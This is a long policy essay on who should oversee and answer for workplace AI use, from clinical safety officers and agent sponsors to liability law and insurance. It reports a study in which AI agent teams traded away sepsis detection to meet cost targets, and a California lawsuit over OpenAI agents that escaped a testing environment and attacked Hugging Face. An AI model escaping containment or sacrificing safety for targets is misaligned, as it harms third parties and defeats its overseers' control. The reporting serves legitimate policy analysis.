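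Officers' lack of time is probably part of the explanation. NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals or mental health services, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average, according to a follow-up analysis reported in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026). The original study found an average of 107 tools per trust, excluding ambulance trusts. That is roughly 80 tools for each full-time officer, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same organisations. Officers typically had other duties too. Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job, which gave the officer authority but very little time.

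The standards are also weaker than they sound. NHS England often calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Newer legislation would let NHS England make future versions binding. The review's focus groups found that the standards lacked rules for governing AI and that compliance was not checked sufficiently. A consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

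It isn't clear whether the clinical safety officer is a steward or an owner. NHS guidance for teams building digital services describes her as "accountable for clinical safety", but the consultancy Safehand writes in *The Clinical Safety Officer* that she isn't personally accountable, because accountability always sits with top management. Safehand's version is fairer to an officer who can't stop a purchase. If a hospital doesn't settle the question in advance, it may settle it after an accident, when her superiors have a strong reason to prefer the NHS version.

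A national commission on AI in healthcare has since recommended sharing responsibility more widely. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* (2026), it wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each supply, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, as the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports, so there are no results yet.

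### A human sponsor for each agent

Some business software requires companies to name a person when they register an AI agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents identities, much like staff accounts, so that administrators can control what the agents can access. Every identity needs a human sponsor from the time it is created, according to Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*.

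In Microsoft's terms, an agent's sponsor represents the business and is accountable for the agent's purpose and for how long the company keeps it. Microsoft uses "owner" to mean a technical administrator, so the sponsor is closer to a use-case owner than to a steward. According to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors can switch an agent on or off but can't change its settings.

This is a useful power, but the sponsor may know little about the domain. The software firm Simform points out that the sponsor is, by default, whoever created the agent. A recruiter who built an agent to make shortlists would be supervising her own work. Microsoft expects customers to have thousands of agents, perhaps millions, and considers manual oversight of them impossible. Its software automates parts of the process, such as updating sponsors.

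These suppliers' product descriptions aren't evidence that sponsors catch mistakes. A company could make the requirement more useful by having the HR steward approve any agent that handles job applications before its sponsor switches it on. The requirement probably wouldn't have covered the recruiters in the hiring case, because they used an ordinary assistant and never created an agent.

### Teams of AI agents with a safety lead

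There is experimental evidence for putting one party in charge of safety, but it comes from teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

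In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the lowest possible average was:

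(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The teams sacrificed patients' safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they discovered this, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This doesn't prove that those differences caused the gap, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't control them.

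The researchers then had the project manager make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. Across the five models, the share of cases caught rose by 26 percentage points, enough to close the average gap. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety.

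The results were weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The lead and the specification together improved it by 8.5 points, compared with the 12.4-point advantage that single agents had over ordinary teams.

The most interesting result for a company may be that making everybody responsible didn't work, since many AI policies do exactly that. This fits older research on human bystanders, which Srinivasan and colleagues draw on. But agents may keep to their own part of a job because their training rewards following instructions, while a recruiter may keep quiet because she wants a promotion. The safety lead could also rewrite another agent's code without an argument, but a colleague would object if an HR steward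 rewrote their shortlist.

The experiment is therefore a reason to try giving a steward real power, but it can't show how well a human steward would do. The agents also knew the safety goal from the start, while nobody at the hiring company had set one or even noticed that one was needed.

### The hiring case with an HR steward

Suppose the company makes a senior recruiter its HR steward for one day a week. In her first month, she sits with each colleague and asks them to show her how they made their last shortlist. One of them opens the assistant and pastes in a batch of applications. The steward can see this new use of AI on the screen, even if her colleague doesn't realise it is new.

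To find out whether the rankings are any good, the steward and a colleague separately grade 100 old applications without looking at the assistant's ranking, then compare the results. She also gives the assistant the same batch several times, with the applications in a different order each time. If one applicant drops from third place to thirtieth, the ranking is unreliable even if it sometimes agrees with the recruiters.

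The steward suspends the ranking and sends her results to the HR manager, who is responsible for this use of the model. The manager could ban it or allow it only if somebody reads every application. The manager also has to decide whether to reopen the rejected applicant's case. If the manager ignores the steward and lets the ranking continue, the company will at least know who made that decision.

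The steward would probably find the practice sooner than a busy manager and test it better. But she would depend just as much as the manager on the model owner and the provider to fix a fault in the model.

### Hidden uses, weak stewards and people without one

A steward can't oversee uses she doesn't know about, and the people who most need her advice may not realise they need it. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write that many clinicians were unaware of the legal obligations that come with digital tools. An NHS England letter about ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes, had exposed the problem. Some NHS organisations couldn't answer freedom of information requests because they had no central register of their tools.

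This objection holds against a steward who waits for people to fill in a form. A steward who watches her colleagues work will find much more unapproved use, as long as they don't expect to be punished for what they show her. She may also notice signs of it, such as a shortlist that used to take two days now taking an hour. She will still miss some, particularly on personal phones.

A steward may also have duties without the power to carry them out. A 2024 survey of clinical safety officers by Digital Health Networks, a professional network, found that they had too little capacity for the work and too little support from senior leaders. According to the survey, these pressures can turn safety checks into box-ticking. NHS England's consultation lists protected time and senior support among what officers might need most.

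An employer can supply both, along with the power to suspend a use temporarily. It should be more careful about giving the steward a permanent veto, because she would then be making the decisions and ought to answer for them. The employer would have a second owner and no independent adviser. If it can't spare anybody's time, it would do better to restrict the use than to appoint a steward in name only.

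Small firms may have nobody to appoint. General practices in England face this problem with clinical safety officers, and NHS England advises those without the expertise to ask their local primary care network or the body that commissions their services for help. The practice remains responsible for using the software safely. A firm with 12 employees could use a steward shared through its trade association, who could write a standard for hiring and test popular assistants against it. But the steward wouldn't be in the office to see how staff used the assistants.

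A consumer who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has no employer overseeing its use, and their doctor may never hear about the conversation. Only the provider can have clinicians test such answers beforehand. It could appoint its own steward for medicine, with access to usage data and the authority to hold back an update that made the model's medical advice worse. The steward would see patterns across many conversations but usually wouldn't find out whether a particular user went to hospital.

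## Making the deployer, the provider or both liable for harm

A steward could persuade the hiring company to reopen the rejected applicant's case, but couldn't make it pay her for the job she lost. She also can't question a model owner she has never heard of. If the company ignores her, she needs a legal claim against somebody.

The threat of claims also changes what firms do beforehand. A company that expects to pay for bad shortlists has a reason to test the assistant on old applications, and a provider that expects to pay has a reason to improve the model. People disagree about whom to make liable because the firm that should compensate the applicant may not be the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

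### The argument for making the deployer pay

The case for deployer liability has four premises:

- The deployer chose to use the model for this work.
- It knows the setting, including who could get hurt.
- It profits from the use.
- It can stop the use.

The hiring company knows the setting, profits from the use and can stop it. The weakest part of the case for holding it liable is the premise that it chose this use, because nobody decided to use the assistant for hiring. But employers are generally responsible for what their employees do in the course of their work, even if no director approved it.

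Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply similar reasoning to company directors. They argue that unapproved use of AI agents is now so common that directors ought to know about the harm it can cause, even if they don't know it is happening. They also point out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the precise way it came about was. An employer could have predicted that an untested ranking would reject some good people, even if it couldn't have predicted that this applicant would come near the bottom of this batch.

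Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that if companies had to pay for their employees' mistakes but could avoid paying for the same mistakes by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace careful staff with error-prone software. On this view, holding deployers liable just removes the legal advantage they would otherwise gain by using AI.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also objects to treating AI agents as independent actors. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as saying at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, but the same reasoning applies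 to a company whose staff instruct them.

These were remarks at a conference, and they don't address agents that do more than anyone asked. The employee who wanted five interview slots filled never told the agent to choose between twenty applicants. Ferguson's principle covers that case only if whoever sets a task also answers for the steps the agent takes to finish it. Laws that require intent are also hard to apply to such agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents, partly because the main federal statute applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally.

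Ferguson has been more reluctant to blame a toolmaker for what its customers do. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and after he became chair the agency set that order aside. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC's complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know customers would break the law with it. A provider that had received repeated complaints about discriminatory shortlists would find it harder to claim it didn't know.

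Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated hiring technology, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. The law covers any technology that processes personal data and produces a ranking, score or recommendation that meaningfully alters an employment decision. Because this definition depends on what the technology did, not on what its provider intended, it would probably cover an office assistant that recruiters had started using to rank applicants. California has barred a similar defence since January 2026, and its rule applies to developers as well as users.

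### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, though it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

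Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Schneier attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's summary. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

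The decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might have had a defence. No outside supplier was a party to the case, so Rivers didn't have to divide the loss between a provider and a deployer.

Fares were also within the chatbot's intended domain. If a home-improvement shop's chatbot wrongly told a customer that the fumes from a paint stripper were safe during pregnancy, the shop would still be responsible for what appeared on its website. But Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which also required reasonable reliance on the answer. The shop could argue that nobody should take medical advice from a home-improvement chatbot. Perversely, this defence gets easier the further the answer is from the chatbot's intended domain,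 although it would be less convincing if the question concerned a product the shop sold.

The rejected applicant couldn't bring this kind of claim. She lost her interview because the recruiters relied on the ranking, but she never saw it and never relied on anything the company told her.

### A bad ranking may break no law

A job applicant may have no claim against anybody if an employer's AI assistant ranks her near the bottom because it misread the layout of her CV. She has suffered a real loss, but in most countries a private employer has no general duty to pick the best applicant, so the company may have done nothing unlawful. Making deployers liable won't help her unless the law also recognises the harm.

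She has a better chance if the ranking discriminated. In the EU, the employer has to prove that there was no discrimination, but only once the applicant shows facts that suggest it. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else or why, though an employer's complete refusal to disclose information may count against it.

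Data protection law may be more useful. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender drew strongly on it. A company whose recruiters read only the top few applications has arguably let the assistant decide about everyone else. If so, the applicant could ask for an explanation and claim compensation for any damage she can prove.

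In the United States, she could argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excluded a protected group, whatever the employer intended. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases lower priority, according to Mills, but applicants can still bring their own.

### Suing the company that made the tool

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether job applicants can also sue the provider. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's human resources software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

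In July 2024 the federal court in northern California rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Under this theory, the vendor could be liable, and that would not relieve the employer of its own liability.

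The age claim has gone furthest. On 16 May 2025 the court conditionally allowed it to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this approval as low. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two appeals courts have held. In June, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is based there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

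More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills, and nobody has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

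Workday is right that an employer's settings may cause a harmful result. But more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to the same filings. If a feature disadvantages older applicants, each employer might see only a few odd rejections, while Workday could see the pattern and change the feature for everyone.

Even a win for Mobley might not help the applicant in the hiring case. Workday sold its features for recruitment, so it is easy to argue that employers delegated part of recruitment to it. The office assistant's provider sold help with documents, and its customer's recruiters never arranged for the provider to screen anyone. The agency argument would be stronger if the provider had advertised the assistant for shortlisting.

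### The argument for making the provider pay

If a model often misreads part-time work as a gap in employment, one repair can protect applicants at every company that uses it. Otherwise, each customer would have to find the fault itself. A firm with 12 employees may not make enough hires in a decade to notice it, and couldn't pay a large award to someone it had wrongly rejected. The provider can test the model on millions of invented applications and spread the cost over all its customers.

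It also seems fair for a provider that earns money by advertising an assistant for every kind of office work to bear some of the losses from that work. The provider could reduce its liability by selling the assistant for fewer purposes.

When a provider serves many users, even a small improvement can prevent many errors. Schneier estimates that Google's AI search summaries would produce 16,000 errors a second if about 10% of them contained mistakes and Google handled 5 trillion searches a year. The actual number would be lower because not every search produces a summary, and most of the errors would be harmless. Still, a modest improvement by Google would prevent more mistakes than millions of users could catch by checking.

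In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI summaries, according to Schneier. Google argued that users could check the results themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

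The German ruling supports provider liability better than the Air Canada decision does, because Google developed the AI. But Google was also the deployer, since it put the summaries on its own search page, so there was no business customer the court could have held liable instead. The ruling is less informative about an employer that uses Google's model to rank applicants, although a court would be unlikely to accept the employer's argument that applicants should have checked the ranking.

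California's case against OpenAI also involves a company using its own models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a testing environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also argues that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

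The state alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, and had said it was strengthening its safeguards. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation, the company's two legal entities would owe only about $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders could well matter more than the fines.

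A win for California would suggest that a provider can't treat an agent's behaviour as an accident if the provider's own testing made that behaviour foreseeable. It wouldn't settle whether the provider is responsible when a customer uses the agent, because the customer would also have made choices.

The main objection to provider liability is that the provider can't see or control its customers' choices. If it had to pay for every bad result, it would in effect be insuring all their work. It might raise prices for everyone or ban the model's use in recruitment altogether, even by companies that test carefully. Customers who never had to pay would also have less reason to read the applications at the bottom of the list.

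### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Hennis explains that the directive treats software as a product and counts AI system providers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

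A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product and its ability to keep learning after release. A provider therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it never intended a particular use. It also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce, which matters for models that change several times a year.

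The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

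Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes a model and builds its own medical chatbot on it might qualify. Recruiters who paste applications into an ordinary assistant probably don't make their company a manufacturer, because they haven't modified the product. The AI Act is stricter, since a change of purpose alone can pass a provider's regulatory duties to the deployer.

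Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. A company can't recover lost business. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own.

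The rejected applicant therefore almost certainly has no claim under the directive. She lost a chance at a salary and possibly suffered discrimination. If the rejection caused medically recognised depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to show that the assistant was unsafe, not just bad at ranking people.

Somebody who asked the same assistant a health question might have a stronger claim against the provider. Suppose an employee asks how many paracetamol tablets she can take with a cold remedy. She follows the assistant's answer, which doesn't account for the paracetamol already in the remedy, and damages her liver. She has suffered an injury, and the provider is a manufacturer that could easily have foreseen the question.

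The provider could argue that it supplied only bad information. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive's recitals likewise exclude information as such. But an assistant's software generates the answer, whereas a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, so a court could reasonably treat a dangerous answer as the software failing to work safely. The point is unsettled.

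### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to the applicant. It concerned fault-based claims under national law, so it could have covered discrimination. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. For example, if the company had ignored the provider's instructions, a court could have presumed that this led to the bad ranking.

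The applicant would still have had to prove the fault, and would first have had to suspect that a high-risk system was involved. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

Some members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members who have pointed to gaps in the law (interviewed in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly argued that the AI Act adequately covers the risks of autonomous agents. The renewed debate follows incidents in which agents reached outside organisations during tests. A law written mainly for those incidents might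 make providers pay for harm caused by their experiments without addressing harm from an employer's use of a model to shortlist job applicants.

In the United States, members of Congress have proposed very different ways to divide liability:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer.
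- The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers under product liability rules. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI. Developers would have to publish documentation about their systems, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own work.

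None of them clearly covers the hiring case. The assistant ranked applicants because recruiters asked it to, so it is hard to call the ranking an unintended action. The calendar agent that chose applicants on its own fits that description better. The recruiters didn't modify the assistant or knowingly misuse it, and they don't belong to a licensed profession. Lummis's approach makes more sense for a doctor, who can judge a model's answer and usually carries insurance, than for a recruiter.

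### What happens if only one party pays

A simplified example shows how the choice of liable party affects prevention. Suppose 100 companies use the same assistant to rank applicants, and each causes an expected €100,000 of harm a year. Each company can cut its harm by 70% by spending €20,000 a year on testing. The provider can cut whatever harm remains by 40% by spending €400,000 once on a repair. For now, assume that everyone knows these figures and that every victim claims in full.

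| In the first year | Harm | Testing | Repair | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | €10 million | €0 | €0 | €10 million |
| Only the deployers test | €3 million | €2 million | €0 | €5 million |
| Only the provider repairs | €6 million | €0 | €400,000 | €6.4 million |
| Both act | €1.8 million | €2 million | €400,000 | €4.2 million |

If only deployers are liable, each one spends €20,000 on testing to avoid €70,000 of harm. That leaves €3 million of harm a year across all 100 deployers. The repair would remove another €1.2 million a year for a one-off cost of €400,000, but the provider has no direct reason to make it because it doesn't pay for the harm. No single deployer would fund the repair either, because its share of the saving is only €12,000 a year.

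If only the provider is liable, it makes the repair, but the deployers have no reason to test. With these figures, making only the provider liable is worse than making only the deployers liable, but it would be cheaper in the first year if testing removed less than about 56% of the harm.

Splitting the cost can make both act. Let *s* be the provider's share of the harm. Once the provider has made the repair, testing saves each company's victims 70% of €60,000, or €42,000 a year. A deployer will test if its share of that saving exceeds the cost:

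(1 − *s*) × €42,000 > €20,000, so *s* must be below about 52%.

Once the deployers have tested, the provider will make the repair if its share of the saving covers the cost in the first year:

*s* × €1.2 million > €400,000, so *s* must be above about 33%.

A provider's share of 40% would therefore give both parties enough reason to act. An even split would only just do so, because testing would save each deployer €21,000 and cost €20,000. A provider that counted several years of savings would make the repair even if its share were smaller. A court wouldn't know any of these figures precisely, so it might easily choose a split that left one party with too little reason to act.

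A fault rule could also lead both parties to act, by making the deployer liable if it failed to test and the provider liable if it failed to repair a known flaw. But if both took these precautions, nobody would have to compensate the victims of the remaining €1.8 million of harm. A court would also have to decide which tests and repairs were reasonable.

The assumption that every victim claims is the least realistic, since rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. If only one in ten claims, a deployer's expected liability falls from €100,000 to €10,000 a year. Testing would then save the deployer only €7,000, so it won't spend the €20,000 that testing costs. Testing becomes worthwhile for the deployer only if more than about 29% of victims claim.

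If the provider were solely liable, the repair would cut its expected bill from €1 million to €600,000 a year. The provider would recover the cost of the repair in the first year and save €400,000 in every later one. With so few claims, provider liability prevents more harm, because deployer liability leads to no testing or repair. This depends on the repair being cheap compared with the total harm, as it is here.

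Deployer liability works even less well in a domain the model was never scoped for. A company that doesn't know its recruiters rank applicants with the assistant won't test it for that, however much it might have to pay for any harm. The threat of liability could still persuade managers to find out how their staff use the assistant, but this benefit is less certain than it is for a known use.

### Contracts, disclaimers and insurance

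Contracts could in theory get the fault repaired. If all 100 deployers agreed to pay the provider an extra €5,000 once, it would receive €500,000 for a repair that cost €400,000, and each deployer would save €12,000 a year. But deployers may not know that the fault exists or be able to check that the provider has fixed it. Each would also prefer the others to pay, since the repair benefits them all. Small firms usually have to accept the provider's standard terms.

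The provider's contract terms often cap its liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If the hiring company had to compensate several applicants, it might recover very little from the provider, even for a fault that only the provider could have found. The cap wouldn't bind the applicants, who never agreed to it, and under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

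A disclaimer can still matter, because a specific warning affects what users can reasonably expect. A recruiter learns something useful from "Don't use this to rank job applicants" but almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes", since she would expect mistakes from any tool or colleague.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim. Several large AI providers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but these promises don't usually extend to discrimination claims. Business terms may also require the customer to indemnify the provider for claims about the customer's use of the model. A large employer could try to negotiate cover for hiring claims caused by a fault in the model. In return, the provider would probably insist that the employer test the assistant and read a sample of low-ranked applications. This would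 give both of them reasons to prevent harm without any new law.

Insurance could help a small deployer pay its victims, but insurers have reason to be cautious. Ordinary employment claims usually arise at one company at a time, while a bad model update could affect thousands of employers in the same week. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Blycha and colleagues warn that if lawmakers made deployers of agents strictly liable without giving them a way to manage and insure the risk, companies might not use agents at all. They promote a legal registry for agents as part of the solution.

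Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025, the company Armilla launched policies with Lloyd's insurers that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. That works for a customer-service chatbot with a known error rate, but it wouldn't work for the recruiters' assistant, because nobody had measured how well it ranked applicants.

The hiring company might also find that its ordinary insurance policy didn't cover the claim. If the insurer had asked what the company used AI for, the IT department would have said, in good faith, that staff used it for emails, documents and meeting notes. The insurer might still dispute a claim about shortlists because nobody had told it that the company used AI for them.
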